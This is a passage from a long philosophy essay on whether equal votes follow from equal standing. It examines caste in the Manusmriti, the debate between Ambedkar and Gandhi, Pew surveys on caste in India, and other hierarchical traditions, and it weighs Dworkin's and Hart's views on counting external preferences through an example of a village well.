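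Estlund accepts the mathematics but asks why decisiveness matters. Tossing a coin between two policies gives nobody a chance of being decisive, yet it seems perfectly fair, because everyone has the same chance of getting the policy they favour. If the goal were to maximise each participant's equal chance of being decisive, we should also want very small assemblies, since each member of a body of three would be decisive half the time.

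The calculation also assumes that other people's votes are unpredictable. In the referendum where nine in ten residents favour the clause on church schools, the vote of the father from another faith will almost certainly not be decisive, and if opinion stays the same his side will lose every time. Saunders (2011), in *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, explains that under lottery voting each side's chance of winning matches its share of support, so the father's side would win about one draw in ten. Amar was concerned with such minorities, including scattered ones such as libertarians and socialists, who may never be numerous enough to win a district. He grants that majority rule has a special appeal where pluralism is genuine. Waldron similarly says that losers may find it easier to accept defeat if they could be in the majority next time.

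A lottery also has drawbacks. A policy that only one resident in a thousand wants has a real chance of becoming law, and if the father loses, the lottery justifies the clause to him no better than a majority vote would. Taking turns at losing makes sense for budgets and parks, but much less for basic liberties.

Estlund concludes that fairness cannot explain why we prefer majority rule to a coin toss. He thinks the explanation must include the tendency of a large and diverse group to make better decisions after discussion. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this idea. If three jurors judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 64.8 percent of the time, and adding jurors raises that figure. But if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right. Waldron doubts that this argument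 can satisfy the losers on a question such as abortion, because they often think that the people who outvoted them are unreliable on that question.

The appeal to better decisions also supports Mill's case for unequal votes. If votes should count because they help a group find the right answer, it is natural to give more weight to people who are better at finding it. Estlund can block this only by holding that people may reasonably distrust any proposed elite but not a large, fair and deliberating majority. That is possible, but it goes well beyond the premise that persons are equals.

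### Equality that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano tries to derive an equal say from equality itself. He argues that laws and policies must treat people as equals in ways they can see, which he calls the principle of public equality. He bases this principle on the idea that justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally.

People disagree about what would serve everyone equally, and *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) explains that Christiano also relies on the limits of human cognition. A city might pick a school policy that serves all families equally, but many of them could not tell that it did, though they could see whether they had an equal say in choosing it. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano derives liberal rights and an economic minimum from the same principle, and uses it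 to limit what a democratic assembly may do.

Christiano's argument improves on the argument from competence because it explains what is wrong with Mill's scheme even if bankers are somewhat wiser on average. Although a labourer can see the rule that gives the banker a second vote, he cannot see that the banker will use it to advance labourers' interests as much as his own. Mill could answer that the labourer cannot see that an equal vote will advance everyone's interests equally either. Christiano therefore needs the further claim that, when people cannot agree on which results are equal, giving them an equal share of power is the right way to show them equal regard.

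Majority rule is harder to derive from equal standing, because a public lottery also gives each person a visibly equal chance. In *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*, Christiano (2015) says that the purpose of the state is to realise justice and that equality constrains how citizens pursue it together. This is some reason to prefer a procedure that responds to argument, but a Borda count can do that as well as a plurality vote can. He also holds that persistent minorities weaken a democracy's legitimate authority, so one person, one vote may not be enough if the same people always lose.

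### Whose votes, which options, how strongly?

Equal standing rules out excluding people because of their caste or creed, but the city must still decide who is part of the group, as well as how to count. If we follow Larmore and start from coercion, the city owes a justification to the people it can fine. If we follow the maxim that what affects all should be decided by all, which Waldron cites for citizens, parents in the next town may have a claim because their children attend the schools. Baum raises the harder case of future generations. Because people discount the future, the interests of those not yet born will probably get little weight unless the designers of a procedure include them. But future people can't vote, and whoever votes on their behalf will have more than one say. Baum also asks about animals, which an equality of persons does not obviously cover.

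The agenda matters even when everyone votes sincerely. Under plurality rule, the nine voters choose the church's schools, and B comes last. If somebody removes B from the ballot beforehand, the same nine people choose secular schools by five to four. Giving everyone an equal right to propose options would help, but people with more money or a bigger audience would still find it easier to get theirs discussed. Andrei Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that different principles of equality should apply to deliberation and to the decision itself, so equal votes do not settle what equality in deliberation requires.

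Finally, the city has to decide whether strength of feeling counts. Suppose the nine voters score A and C from 0 to 10. The four church supporters give A 10 and C 0, while the other five, who only slightly prefer C, give C 6 and A 5. The church's schools win 65 to 30 on points but lose five to four on votes. Scoring and voting are both anonymous. Scoring rewards exaggeration, because if the five had given C 10 and A 0, C would have won 50 to 40.

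Even if everyone scored honestly, it would not be clear that intensity should count. If voters are reporting how a policy would affect them, ignoring intensity treats a mild inconvenience like a serious loss, which seems to fall short of equal concern for people. But if they are judging what is just, someone who is very sure has no better claim to be right than someone who has doubts. People voting on church schools usually do both. A mother might want a place for her own daughter and also think that no city should pay for religion.

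## Which traditions reject equal standing, and at which level?

The charge that equal standing takes sides against hierarchical traditions assumes that such traditions exist and that their adherents mean what they profess. These are factual assumptions, but they are hard to check. An old law code may rank people in ways that most of its modern readers reject, and someone who ranks his neighbours every day may deny it to a pollster. The level at which a tradition rejects equal standing also matters. A believer who thinks that only men should be priests rejects far less of it than one who thinks that women's lives matter less.

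Caste is the hardest case for defenders of equal standing because its classical texts rank people by birth and treat the ranking as sacred.

### What the Manusmriti grades

The best known of these texts is the Manusmriti, a Sanskrit work of 2,685 verses on law and conduct. *The Laws of Manu, Chapter 1* (Groff 2021) dates it to about 100 BCE but notes serious debate about its age. The Manusmriti divides people into four classes, called varnas. In verse 1.31 of George Bühler's translation, *The Laws of Manu*, the creator brings forth the Brahmins from his mouth, the Kshatriyas from his arms, the Vaishyas from his thighs and the Shudras from his feet. Verses 1.87–91 list their duties in the same order. Brahmins teach scripture and perform sacrifices, Kshatriyas protect the people, and Vaishyas farm, trade and lend money. The only occupation given to Shudras is serving the other three classes.

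In the *Manusmriti*, penalties depend on the varna of both the offender and the victim. In Jha's translation, *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, a Brahmin owes a fine of fifty for abusing a Kshatriya, twenty-five for a Vaishya and twelve for a Shudra (8.268). Penalties for insults in the other direction are heavier. A Kshatriya who defames a Brahmin owes a hundred (8.267). A Shudra who grossly insults one of the "twice-born", meaning the three upper varnas, loses his tongue, and the stated reason is his low origin (8.270). A low-caste man who injures a superior loses whichever limb he used (8.279).

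The *Laws of Manu* protects Brahmins better but also expects more of them. Under verses 8.337–338, a Brahmin's guilt for theft is at least eight times a Shudra's. Only Brahmins may speak for the law, and verse 8.20 lets a king take legal advice from a man who is a Brahmin in name only, but never from a Shudra. The code also ranks people by sex. Verse 9.3 places a woman under her father, then her husband, then her sons.

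All this denies equal status and an equal say. It is less clear whether it also denies equal worth. Under verse 11.127, the penance for killing a virtuous Shudra is a sixteenth of the penance for killing a Brahmin, which strongly suggests that his life is worth less. A defender could reply that rank belongs to a birth and not to a soul, since verse 9.335 promises an obedient Shudra a higher birth next time. Souls might then have equal worth over many lives. But that would not improve the Shudra's position in his present life, and it justifies that position only to someone who already believes in rebirth.

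A law code doesn't show what courts did, and kings may have ignored many of these verses. Translators also disagree about them. The introduction to Doniger and Smith's translation, *The Laws of Manu* (1992), has a section titled "Why Buhler is Not Good Enough". But even an imperfect translation shows who is fined more.

### Graded inequality

B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer and politician from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable, thought the ranks between castes mattered as much as the distance from top to bottom. By his count, the four varnas had become some four thousand castes, which are hereditary groups that marry among themselves. Ambedkar (1944), in *Annihilation of Caste*, observed that each caste takes consolation in standing above some other. Members who claim the right to dine or marry with the caste above are told at once that they must grant the same right to the caste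 below. Most castes therefore had their standing above others to lose, unlike the workers whom Marx told they had nothing to lose but their chains.

In a passage reproduced in Velivada's *Caste and Graded Inequality*, Ambedkar explains why he thought graded inequality was so durable. He wrote that plain inequality, with only masters and servants, "does not last long" because the servants' shared grievance can unite them against their masters. In his view, graded inequality divides people lower down because nearly everyone ranks above someone else.

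Ambedkar wrote *Annihilation of Caste* in 1936 as a speech for the Jat-Pat-Todak Mandal, a society of Hindu reformers in Lahore. The organisers asked him to cut passages that attacked the sacred books. He refused, they cancelled the conference, and he published the speech himself.

Ambedkar and the reformers disagreed about what keeps caste going. The reformers wanted people of different castes to eat together and marry one another. Ambedkar agreed that intermarriage was the real remedy, but he argued that few Hindus wanted it because their religion taught them not to. In his view, people observed caste from devotion, not from cruelty or stupidity, so it was useless to scold them while leaving the authority of the shastras, the sacred law books, intact. In The Caravan's *The Doctor and the Saint*, Arundhati Roy takes his real target to be moderate Hindus, who believed in the shastras and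 also considered themselves liberals.

B. R. Ambedkar, a fierce opponent of caste, thought its adherents were sincere, which supports the objection. But he did not think everyone who put up with caste believed in it. He argued that the lower castes became reconciled to servitude as their fate because they had no arms to rebel with and no schooling to help them work out how to escape. If he was right, their acquiescence is weak evidence that they believed in the ranking.

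Ambedkar argued for equality while accepting that people differ in their powers, which he traced to heredity, to upbringing and education, and to effort. He held that it may be just to reward effort, but that when some people start with family money and connections, competition selects the privileged rather than the able. He added that a statesman deals with too many people to assess each one, so he has to treat them all alike as a rough rule, even if equality is a fiction. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a believer in caste could answer that sorting people by birth is also a rough rule and requires no individual assessment. They would find the argument about effort harder to answer, because it excludes advantages of birth as a basis for reward.

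### Gandhi's varna without rank

Mohandas Gandhi replied that summer in his weekly paper, *Harijan*. He agreed that caste was harmful but claimed that it had nothing to do with religion. He distinguished it from varna, which he said taught each person to earn a living by following the ancestral calling and defined duties rather than rights. He held that all callings, from a Brahmin's teaching to a scavenger's work, had equal status and equal merit before God, and that any varna claiming superiority over another broke the law of varna. He could dismiss the verses that contradicted this view because he refused to accept as God's word anything that reason could not test or the spirit could not experience.

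Ambedkar answered that caste means following an inherited calling regardless of talent, and that Gandhi had therefore kept caste under another name. Members of the Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, proposed to assign varna by worth. Ambedkar found this more sensible but still rejected it, arguing that people cannot be sorted into four kinds and that the old names would keep suggesting rank by birth. He also pointed out that Gandhi came from a trading caste but had never traded and had trained as a lawyer. Gandhi's youngest son had married a Brahmin's daughter and worked for a newspaper owner, apparently without reproach from his father. Ambedkar asked whether a man must keep to his ancestors' trade even if he finds it immoral.

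Gandhi had appealed to the Hindu saints as the best interpreters of the faith. Ambedkar replied that the saints never attacked caste. Eknath, famous for dining with untouchables, believed that a bath in the Ganges would wash off the pollution. The saints taught that all men were equal in the eyes of God, which Ambedkar called "a very different and a very innocuous proposition".

In his account of varna, Gandhi plainly affirms equal worth and, in words, equal status as well. But Ambedkar had already pointed out that if only Brahmins receive an education and only Kshatriyas bear arms, a Shudra depends on them for knowledge and protection and has no remedy when they fail him. Calling all three occupations equally honourable does not remove that dependence, so a person in Gandhi's scheme could have the same honour as everyone else and still have a lower place in practice.

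### Is hierarchy a value of its own?

The French anthropologist Louis Dumont thought that egalitarians misunderstand caste because they see only unfairness in it. In *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966), he argued that hierarchy is a value in its own right, which ranks the parts of a society by their relation to the whole. Much of his evidence concerned Brahmins. A king has land, wealth and soldiers, but the priest ranks above him because caste ranks people by purity rather than power. If Dumont was right, caste poses a strong objection to equal standing, because people who live by it are pursuing a different good and not just falling short of equality.

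Gerald Berreman, another anthropologist, replied in "The Brahmanical View of Caste" (1971) that Dumont had described the system as those at the top would like others to see it. Dumont relied heavily on Sanskrit texts, which Brahmins wrote, but people in lower castes often experienced caste as coercion. Joan Mencher made a similar case in "The Caste System Upside Down" (1974), drawing on her work among the Paraiyans, a south Indian caste of mostly landless labourers. She argued that, from their position, caste worked as a system of economic exploitation.

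Michael Moffatt's findings complicate this criticism. In *An Untouchable Community in South India* (1979), he described untouchable castes in a Tamil village who ranked one another by the same ideas of purity that placed them all at the bottom. Moffatt saw this as a sign that they shared the caste system's values. But their ranking fits Ambedkar's account equally well, because in a graded order almost everyone gains something from having others below them. Ambedkar also described the Sonars, a goldsmith caste of western India, who called themselves Brahmins and copied the Brahmins' dress and greeting. The Brahmins had the practice suppressed, and even obtained an order from the East India Company's authorities in Bombay. In claiming a higher rank, the Sonars did not necessarily reject caste ranking itself.

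Dumont gives good reason to think that many people believe, as a moral conviction, that others rank below them. His critics give good reason to doubt that nearly as many people accept that they themselves rank below others. Without that acceptance, a tradition can hardly have the sincere agreement of all its members.

### One person, one vote

India's constitution came into force in January 1950 and gave every adult citizen one vote, in a society that still practised caste. Colonial law had tied the vote largely to property, tax and education. Provincial legislatures elected under those limits chose the Constituent Assembly that ended them, so a privileged electorate had again, indirectly, chosen the people who would widen it.

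Article 17 of India's constitution abolishes untouchability, forbids its practice in any form and makes it an offence to impose any disability because of it. Article 15 forbids the state from discriminating by caste, among other grounds. Neither abolishes caste itself. A Brahmin can no longer lawfully bar a Dalit (the name many people from the untouchable castes now use for themselves) from a village well, but he may still refuse to let his daughter marry one.

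Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, warned in his closing speech on 25 November 1949 that India was about to enter "a life of contradictions". In politics, each person would have one vote and each vote one value, but in social and economic life Indians would continue to deny that each person had one value. He thought the country had to remove this contradiction quickly, or those who suffered from inequality would blow up the political democracy that the Assembly had built.

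Women in newly independent India had an equal right to vote, but many lived by a custom under which a respectable woman had no public name. Ramachandra Guha recounts in *India after Gandhi* (2007) that many would identify themselves to the officials compiling the first electoral roll only as somebody's wife or mother. The election commissioner insisted on proper names, and some 2.8 million women lost their place on the roll.

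The constitution also reserves some parliamentary seats for candidates from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for the formerly untouchable castes. Voters of every caste in these constituencies have an equal vote, so the count is anonymous among voters, but only members of the Scheduled Castes may stand. The rule is meant to protect people who might otherwise have equal votes and never see one of their own elected.

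India has voted on these terms for more than seventy years. Some high-caste voters may have accepted them only to secure independence and peace, so their participation does not mean they accept the underlying premise.

### What Indians tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about caste* (2021) draws on one of the largest surveys of religion in India. Between November 2019 and March 2020, local interviewers questioned 29,999 adults face to face in 17 languages. The survey covered nearly all the states and union territories, according to IDR's *How India thinks about religion* (2021).

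About 63 percent of respondents opposed mixed marriage, according to BOOM's *Most Indians Oppose Interfaith and Intercaste Marriages*. Maryknoll Magazine's *Pew Study* (2021) reports that 64 percent of Hindus and 74 percent of Muslims said it was very important to stop women from marrying outside their caste, compared with about a third of Christians. Majorities of every major caste group, including the lower ones, wanted to prevent such marriages. Seven in ten respondents told Pew Research Center that all or most of their close friends shared their caste.

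Other answers seem more egalitarian. 72 percent of Hindus, 69 percent of Muslims and 83 percent of Christians would accept a member of a lower caste as a neighbour. Only 20 percent of Indians saw a lot of discrimination against the Scheduled Castes, though among converts to Christianity the figure was 47 percent, according to Maryknoll Magazine.

These figures are limited evidence about equal standing. People who want their children to marry within the caste may think other castes inferior, or they may simply want to keep a community together. The Muslim figure suggests that scripture is not the only cause, since Islam has no text that ranks castes as the Manusmriti does. A person can also accept a Dalit neighbour without letting him into the kitchen. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, 27 percent of households admitted that someone in the family practised untouchability in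 some form.

The economist Shareen Joshi (2021) argues that Pew's survey defines caste narrowly and interprets it broadly, based on assumptions far removed from how people live it. None of the survey's questions about marriage, friends or neighbours asks whether some people's lives matter more than others'.

In Pew's next report from the same interviews, *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* (2022), 80 percent of respondents said it was very important for women to have the same rights as men, yet 87 percent agreed that a wife must always obey her husband. If everyone answered both questions, at least two-thirds agreed with both. Like the legislator who gives women reasons for their subjection, these respondents accept equality as a general principle but reject it as a rule for the household.

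### Aristotle on natural slaves

Aristotle comes closer to denying equal worth outright than Gandhi or any other modern defender of varna does. In the first book of the *Politics*, he argues that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves. He says they are better off with a master, just as the body is better off ruled by the soul. In the third book he directly states that the slave's interests count for less, saying that a master rules chiefly for his own benefit and only incidentally for the slave's.

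He does criticise people who think a master should give slaves only orders and no reasons, and he says slaves need admonition even more than children do. But a master who explains an order to a man he thinks incapable of judging it is not offering him a justification in Larmore's sense.

Greeks disagreed about slavery. Aristotle reports opponents who held that it rests on convention and force, and he concedes that captives taken in war may not be natural slaves. His argument also depends on the claim that some adults cannot deliberate and that masters can identify them. Someone who learned that this was false would lose his reason for supporting slavery and might find that he had no deeper objection to equal worth. Aristotle's position is therefore easier to change than that of a believer who holds that God created the ranks.

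### Equal before God, unequal in law or office

Religious traditions more often affirm equality at the deepest level and withhold it at the others. According to verse 49:13 of the Qur'an, all people descend from one man and one woman, and only piety makes a person noble before God. Classical Muslim jurists nevertheless gave Jews, Christians and some others under Muslim rule a protected but lower status. These people paid a special poll tax and in return kept their worship and much of their family law. They could not hold the highest offices, and most jurists did not accept their testimony against Muslims.

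The schools of law disagreed about the extent of the difference. When someone killed a Jew or Christian under Muslim protection, Hanafi jurists generally required the same compensation as for a Muslim. Malikis required half, and Shafi'is a third. The sociologist Recep Şentürk traces such differences to a dispute about why human life is inviolable. On his account, the Hanafis held that being human is enough, while their opponents tied protection to faith or to a treaty. So some jurists within the tradition affirmed equal worth, while others came close to denying it.

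Unlike a Shudra, a Christian could leave his inferior status by converting. But this hardly made the rule more justifiable to him, since the state offered him equality only if he gave up his faith. The Muslim jurist Abdullahi An-Na'im argues in *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990) that such rules were specific to their time and that non-Muslims should have equal citizenship.

Some Christian teaching raises a different problem because it affirms the equal worth of men and women but reserves certain roles for men. The Danvers Statement, which a group of American evangelicals drew up in 1987, holds that men and women are equal before God as persons, but that husbands should lead their families and some governing and teaching roles in the church belong to men. The Catholic Church also affirms the equal dignity of women but ordains only men. Supporters of these positions say that a difference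 in role is not a difference in worth, and this is true of most roles, as when a patient obeys her surgeon without being his inferior.

Rebecca Merrill Groothuis, an evangelical critic, argues in "Equal in Being, Unequal in Role" (2004) that a wife's subordination to her husband is not comparable to a patient's deference to a surgeon. A surgeon's authority depends on training, covers only surgery and ends when the patient goes home. On the view Groothuis opposes, a wife's subordination lasts for life, extends to most of what she does and depends only on her being a woman. Groothuis concludes that such an inequality cannot be a matter of role alone. Her argument is powerful, though it counts more against permanent authority in marriage than against a rule about who may lead a service.

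Even so, these churches need not conflict with Larmore's principle, since a woman who dislikes her church's rule on ordination can leave without paying a fine. Most Christians who defend that rule, and so deny women an equal say in the church, also accept that women should vote in national elections.

### Confucian roles

Confucian ethics gives people duties that depend on their relationships, such as those of parent and child or ruler and subject, and many of these relationships are unequal. Daniel Bell and Wang Pei defend a modern version in *Just Hierarchy* (2020). They support only hierarchies that benefit the people in them, and they reject ranking by race, sex or caste. In some of the hierarchies they support, people's positions change over a lifetime, as when the young defer to the old and later become old themselves. In politics, Bell and Wang favour choosing a large country's top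 leaders by ability and virtue rather than by popular election.

This proposal denies people an equal say but not equal worth. Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius, agreed when asked that anyone could become a sage like the legendary kings Yao and Shun. Bell and Wang can therefore say that everyone has the same moral potential but some people have developed it further. The proposal resembles Mill's extra votes, and Estlund's reply to Mill also applies to it.

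It also has Confucian critics. Stephen Angle, in *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy* (2012), argues that people need to take part in politics to develop virtue, so a Confucian who wants everyone to become good has reason to include everyone. Sungmoon Kim defends a fully democratic Confucianism in *Democracy after Virtue* (2018), partly on the grounds that East Asian citizens now disagree too much about values to leave decisions to a virtuous few. Neither asks Confucians to give up respect for parents or teachers. The disagreement is about whether politics should include any similar deference.

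### Where the denials fall

The table sets the main positions against the four levels.

| Position | Equal worth | Equal claim to a justification | Equal status | Equal say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manusmriti | Denied, at least within one life | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Gandhi on varna | Affirmed | Affirmed | Affirmed in words, doubtful in practice | Affirmed |
| Aristotle on natural slaves | Denied | Denied, though masters should explain | Denied | Denied |
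| Classical Islamic law on non-Muslims | Disputed among jurists | Denied where the reason depends on Islam | Denied | Denied |
| Christian teaching on male leadership | Affirmed | Affirmed, mostly from scripture | Affirmed in law, limited in family or church | Affirmed in the state, limited in church |
| Bell and Wang's Confucianism | Affirmed | Affirmed | Largely affirmed | Denied for top leaders |

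Among these six positions, outright denial of equal worth is rarer than denial of equal status or an equal say, and it appears mostly in the oldest texts. The sample is small, though, and including racial supremacists would add a modern denial of equal worth. There is also reason to discount some of the affirmations. Anyone who defends a hierarchy today knows that his audience expects him to mention equal dignity, and he gives up little by doing so, as Ambedkar saw with the saints.

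The pattern weakens the objection if equal standing means only equal worth, because many supposed opponents accept that people have equal worth. But a defender of equal votes cannot treat this broad agreement as agreement that everyone's vote should count equally.

The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Fewer people reject equal standing altogether than the phrase "hierarchical tradition" suggests, and the people a tradition ranks lowest are often among its critics. But some people sincerely reject the idea that everyone has an equal claim to a justification or an equal say, and the premise of equal respect begins to constrain a procedure at these levels.

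## Should an equal procedure count the view that people are unequal?

Some of the people whose values a procedure combines will think that others in the group should count for less. If the procedure counts that view like any other, people can end up with unequal standing even though their views were counted equally. If it excludes the view, someone has decided which views should count, and the procedure seems to rest on more than the thin premise of equal respect for persons.

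Suppose a village of 100 people bars 40 of them from its well, as many caste rules about water do. The council asks everyone to score a proposal to open the well to all. Each of the 40 gives it +3, because they now walk to a distant stream. Each of the other 60 gives it −1 because they would have to queue, and a further −2 because they think it wrong for people of low birth to drink there at all.

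| | Own gains and losses only | With views about the excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 40 excluded people | 40 × 3 = +120 | +120 |
| 60 others, for the queue | 60 × −1 = −60 | −60 |
| 60 others, for the excluded having access | not counted | 60 × −2 = −120 |
| Total | +60 | −60 |

The well opens under the first total and stays closed under the second. The council counted every person once in both sums, and both satisfy anonymity. Yet the second total, −60, is what the council would have reached by counting only the queue and ignoring the 40, because the others' opinion of the 40 exactly cancels everything the 40 asked for.

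An ordinary ballot would not show why people voted as they did. The 60 would vote no whether they minded the queue or the people in it, and the well would stay closed by 60 votes to 40.

### Dworkin's charge of double counting

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin used the term "external preferences" for views like the −2, which are about what other people should get or how much they should count. Personal preferences are about what one wants for oneself. Dworkin argued that external preferences corrupt a utilitarian sum of everyone's satisfactions, because a person's share then depends partly on what others think of him. He thought they corrupt a majority vote in the same way.

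He said that counting them is a form of double counting. If people who never swim support a new pool for the swimmers' sake, the swimmers' wish gets extra weight from people with nothing to gain. In the village, the extra weight works against the 40.

Personal and external preferences are often hard to separate. A villager may say he cares only about his own cup and does not want to drink after a low-born neighbour. That sounds personal, but Dworkin would treat it as external because it depends on the villager's ranking of the neighbour. By contrast, Dworkin would count the preference of a white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black applicants only because it would improve his own chances, and that of a villager who wants the 40 kept away only because he hates queues.

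Because no ballot can separate these motives, Dworkin proposed rights rather than a filter on individual votes. Where external preferences are likely to turn the outcome against some liberty, people should have a right to it that a majority cannot override. On this argument, the 40 could claim a right to use the well, however the village votes.

### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Dworkin in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979; reprinted in Nino, *Rights*, 1992). Hart says double counting means giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the swimming pool case, he argues, the non-swimmer has only one preference, which favours someone else, and ignoring it would be "undercounting" him. Hart suspects that the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may have tipped the balance when England relaxed its law against homosexual acts in 1967. He asks how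 the defeated side could complain that counting this support had failed to treat them as equals.

Suppose instead that only 10 of the village's 100 people are excluded. They gain 30 points if the well opens, and the other 90 people lose 90 points because of the queue, so the total is −60 before external preferences are counted. If 40 of the 90 are reformers who each add +2 because they want their neighbours to have water, the total rises to +20 and the well opens. A council that ignored all external preferences would keep it closed.

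The example also supports another of Hart's points, that personal preferences can do as much damage as external ones. Ten people could go without the well merely because ninety dislike queuing. Hart concludes that some liberties are too important to be decided by counting preferences, and that their defenders have to say why they are important. Dworkin had hoped to avoid having to make that argument by finding a fault in the way a vote or a utilitarian sum counts preferences. Hart adds that Dworkin's approach makes rights depend on prejudice, so people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant.

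Hart also denies that losing a vote to other people's external preferences is an insult. The message to the losers may be not that they are inferior but only that there are too few of them: "Increase your numbers and then your views may win out." A majority may think a minority's way of life sinful and still regard its members as equals, or even act out of concern for them.

This reply is convincing when the dispute is about worship or sex, but less so in the well example. The 60 object to who the 40 are, not to anything they believe or do. Because birth determines membership in their group, the 40 cannot recruit others and can only try to persuade them, and Hart grants that prejudice can unite a majority so firmly that a despised minority has no fair chance to argue its case. His reply therefore defeats the claim that every external preference corrupts a count, but it gives much weaker support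 for counting preferences about rank.

His further claim, that people denied a liberty suffer from its loss and not from the inequality, also fits the village only in part. Closing the well to all 100 people would indeed make matters worse. But when Ambedkar led a 1927 campaign for access to a public water tank at Mahad, in western India, he told his followers that they were going there to assert that they were human beings like everyone else, and not merely to drink.

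### Dworkin's answer

Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, gives a version of the argument that does not rely on the idea of double counting. He imagines a community where many people are so fond of Sarah that they want her preferences to count twice. If a utilitarian counts their wish, Sarah gets more than her own preferences would have given her, even though the reason for summing preferences was that nobody's count for more than anyone else's. The same problem arises if the utilitarian counts a Nazi's wish that Jews have less because they are Jews.

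Counting everyone equally is itself a theory about how much people matter. Anyone who adopts it must regard the Nazi's rival theory as false, and cannot also treat that rival theory as one more preference to satisfy. If a council tells the 40 villagers that their need for water matters as much as anyone's, it cannot then deduct 120 points because other people say that need matters less.

This is the best available answer to the dilemma. The filter is still not neutral, but it comes from the premise of equal standing rather than from an added value. Someone who rejects the −2 for this reason needs no opinion on whether the villagers are malicious or whether water matters more than a short queue. The answer also meets much of Hart's objection about undercounting, because it still counts the non-swimmers' wish for a pool, which contradicts nothing in the theory.

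But this argument covers only views about how much people count. Dworkin also wants to exclude moral disapproval of the way other people live, and defends a right not to suffer disadvantage because fellow citizens think one's way of life ignoble. This is harder to derive from equality alone. Hart notes that Dworkin himself describes a conservative conception of equal concern, on which a government treats all its citizens as a good man would wish to be treated. A conservative who wants to ban pornography for everyone's good might accept that every person counts for one. The 60 villagers cannot accept that, so the argument is strongest in the case of hierarchical traditions.

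### Harsanyi and the limits of goodwill

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi also wanted to keep some preferences out of the sum. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is left out of the sum.

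Harsanyi's ban on malice does not obviously apply to a sincere believer in rank, who may feel no spite. One of the 60 might feel goodwill toward the 40 and give them food in a bad year, but still believe that they should not use the well.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, offers two ways to deal with such a person. One is to count only informed preferences, those a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. If the villager thinks that his neighbours' touch spoils the water, the council can disregard his objection because it rests on a mistake about the water. This does not help if he thinks that people of low birth deserve less, since no fact about the well will change his mind.

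Harsanyi recommends the other, blunter way, which is to exclude all external preferences from the social utility function, the formula that combines individual utilities into a measure of what is best for everyone. That removes the villager's objection, but it also removes the goodwill of the 40 reformers, even though Harsanyi insists in the same paper that people have genuine altruistic concern for one another. One reason to exclude even goodwill is that a child with a dozen fond aunts would otherwise count for more than an orphan. Still, it seems odd to protect an excluded minority by ignoring the goodwill of everyone who takes its side.

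Sen and Williams point out that valuing personal preferences above external ones means giving up welfarism, the view that we should judge states of affairs only by how well people fare or how far they get what they want. In their example, Mr A does not want to read a book, but he cares even more that Ms B not read it. His stronger desire need not have more moral weight, because what she reads is her affair. This is plausible for books, but it relies on a view about which matters belong to whom. The villagers disagree about that, since the 60 regard the well as theirs.

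T. M. Scanlon would compare the importance of the benefits and burdens themselves, rather than the strength of people's preferences about them. In an essay that Nino also reprints, he argues that a majority's intense wish to spread its religion has no bearing on a lukewarm minority's right to religious freedom. Similarly, a long walk for water would presumably outweigh a queue, however strongly the 60 felt. This approach works well for the village, including the version with only 10 excluded people, but it requires somebody to rank the benefits and burdens, and equal standing does not determine that ranking.

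### An equal vote to end equal votes

Suppose the 60 now propose to take the vote away from the 40. Everyone votes, each ballot counts once, and the proposal passes by 60 to 40.

Hart's advice to the losers would no longer help much. Before the vote, the 40 needed to win over 11 of the other 60 to have a majority of 51 to 49. Afterwards, they would need to persuade 31 of the 60 to restore their votes, and they would have no votes to offer in return.

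This result violates the premise that people have equal standing, and on Larmore's account no vote can cancel that premise. The village also loses its usual answer to people who dislike a decision, that they had the same say as everyone else. It could give the 40 that answer about the vote that disenfranchised them, but not about later decisions.

Another question is who may stop the majority. Many constitutions make equal votes hard or impossible to repeal. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority would have blocked the 60. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids any amendment that affects its principles of human dignity and democracy.

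Entrenchment does not always work. South Africa's founding constitution required two-thirds of both houses of parliament, sitting together, to strike voters in the Cape from the common roll because of their race. Parliament met that requirement in 1936 and removed black voters. In 1951 it tried to remove "Coloured" voters (the official term for people of mixed descent) by an ordinary majority, but the courts struck down the law. The government then enlarged the Senate with its own supporters and got its two-thirds in 1956. The electorate was already far from equal, but the case shows that a special majority only delays a determined party that controls the other rules.

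Dworkin and Waldron disagree about whether such protections take anything away from democracy. Dworkin thinks democracy loses nothing when judges strike down a law that really would have undermined it. Waldron replies that something is lost whenever people without an equal mandate from the citizens settle a question about democracy, even if they settle it correctly. He also rejects the comparison between such protections and Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Ulysses knew that he would be out of his mind, whereas citizens who reopen a question about rights may simply disagree with those who settled it.

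Equal standing implies that abolishing equal votes is wrong, so abolition should not be treated like other policies. Waldron is right that a two-thirds rule lets a minority prevail over a majority, and equal standing does not determine whether to trust judges, a second chamber or the voters to protect equal votes. That choice also depends on who is likely to do the job well.

### Rawls on tolerating the intolerant

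In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks a similar question about religious sects that would suppress other faiths if they could. He thinks an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain in good faith only about violations of principles they accept. But this does not entitle others to suppress the sect, because its members still have equal liberty under a just constitution, even though they reject that constitution.

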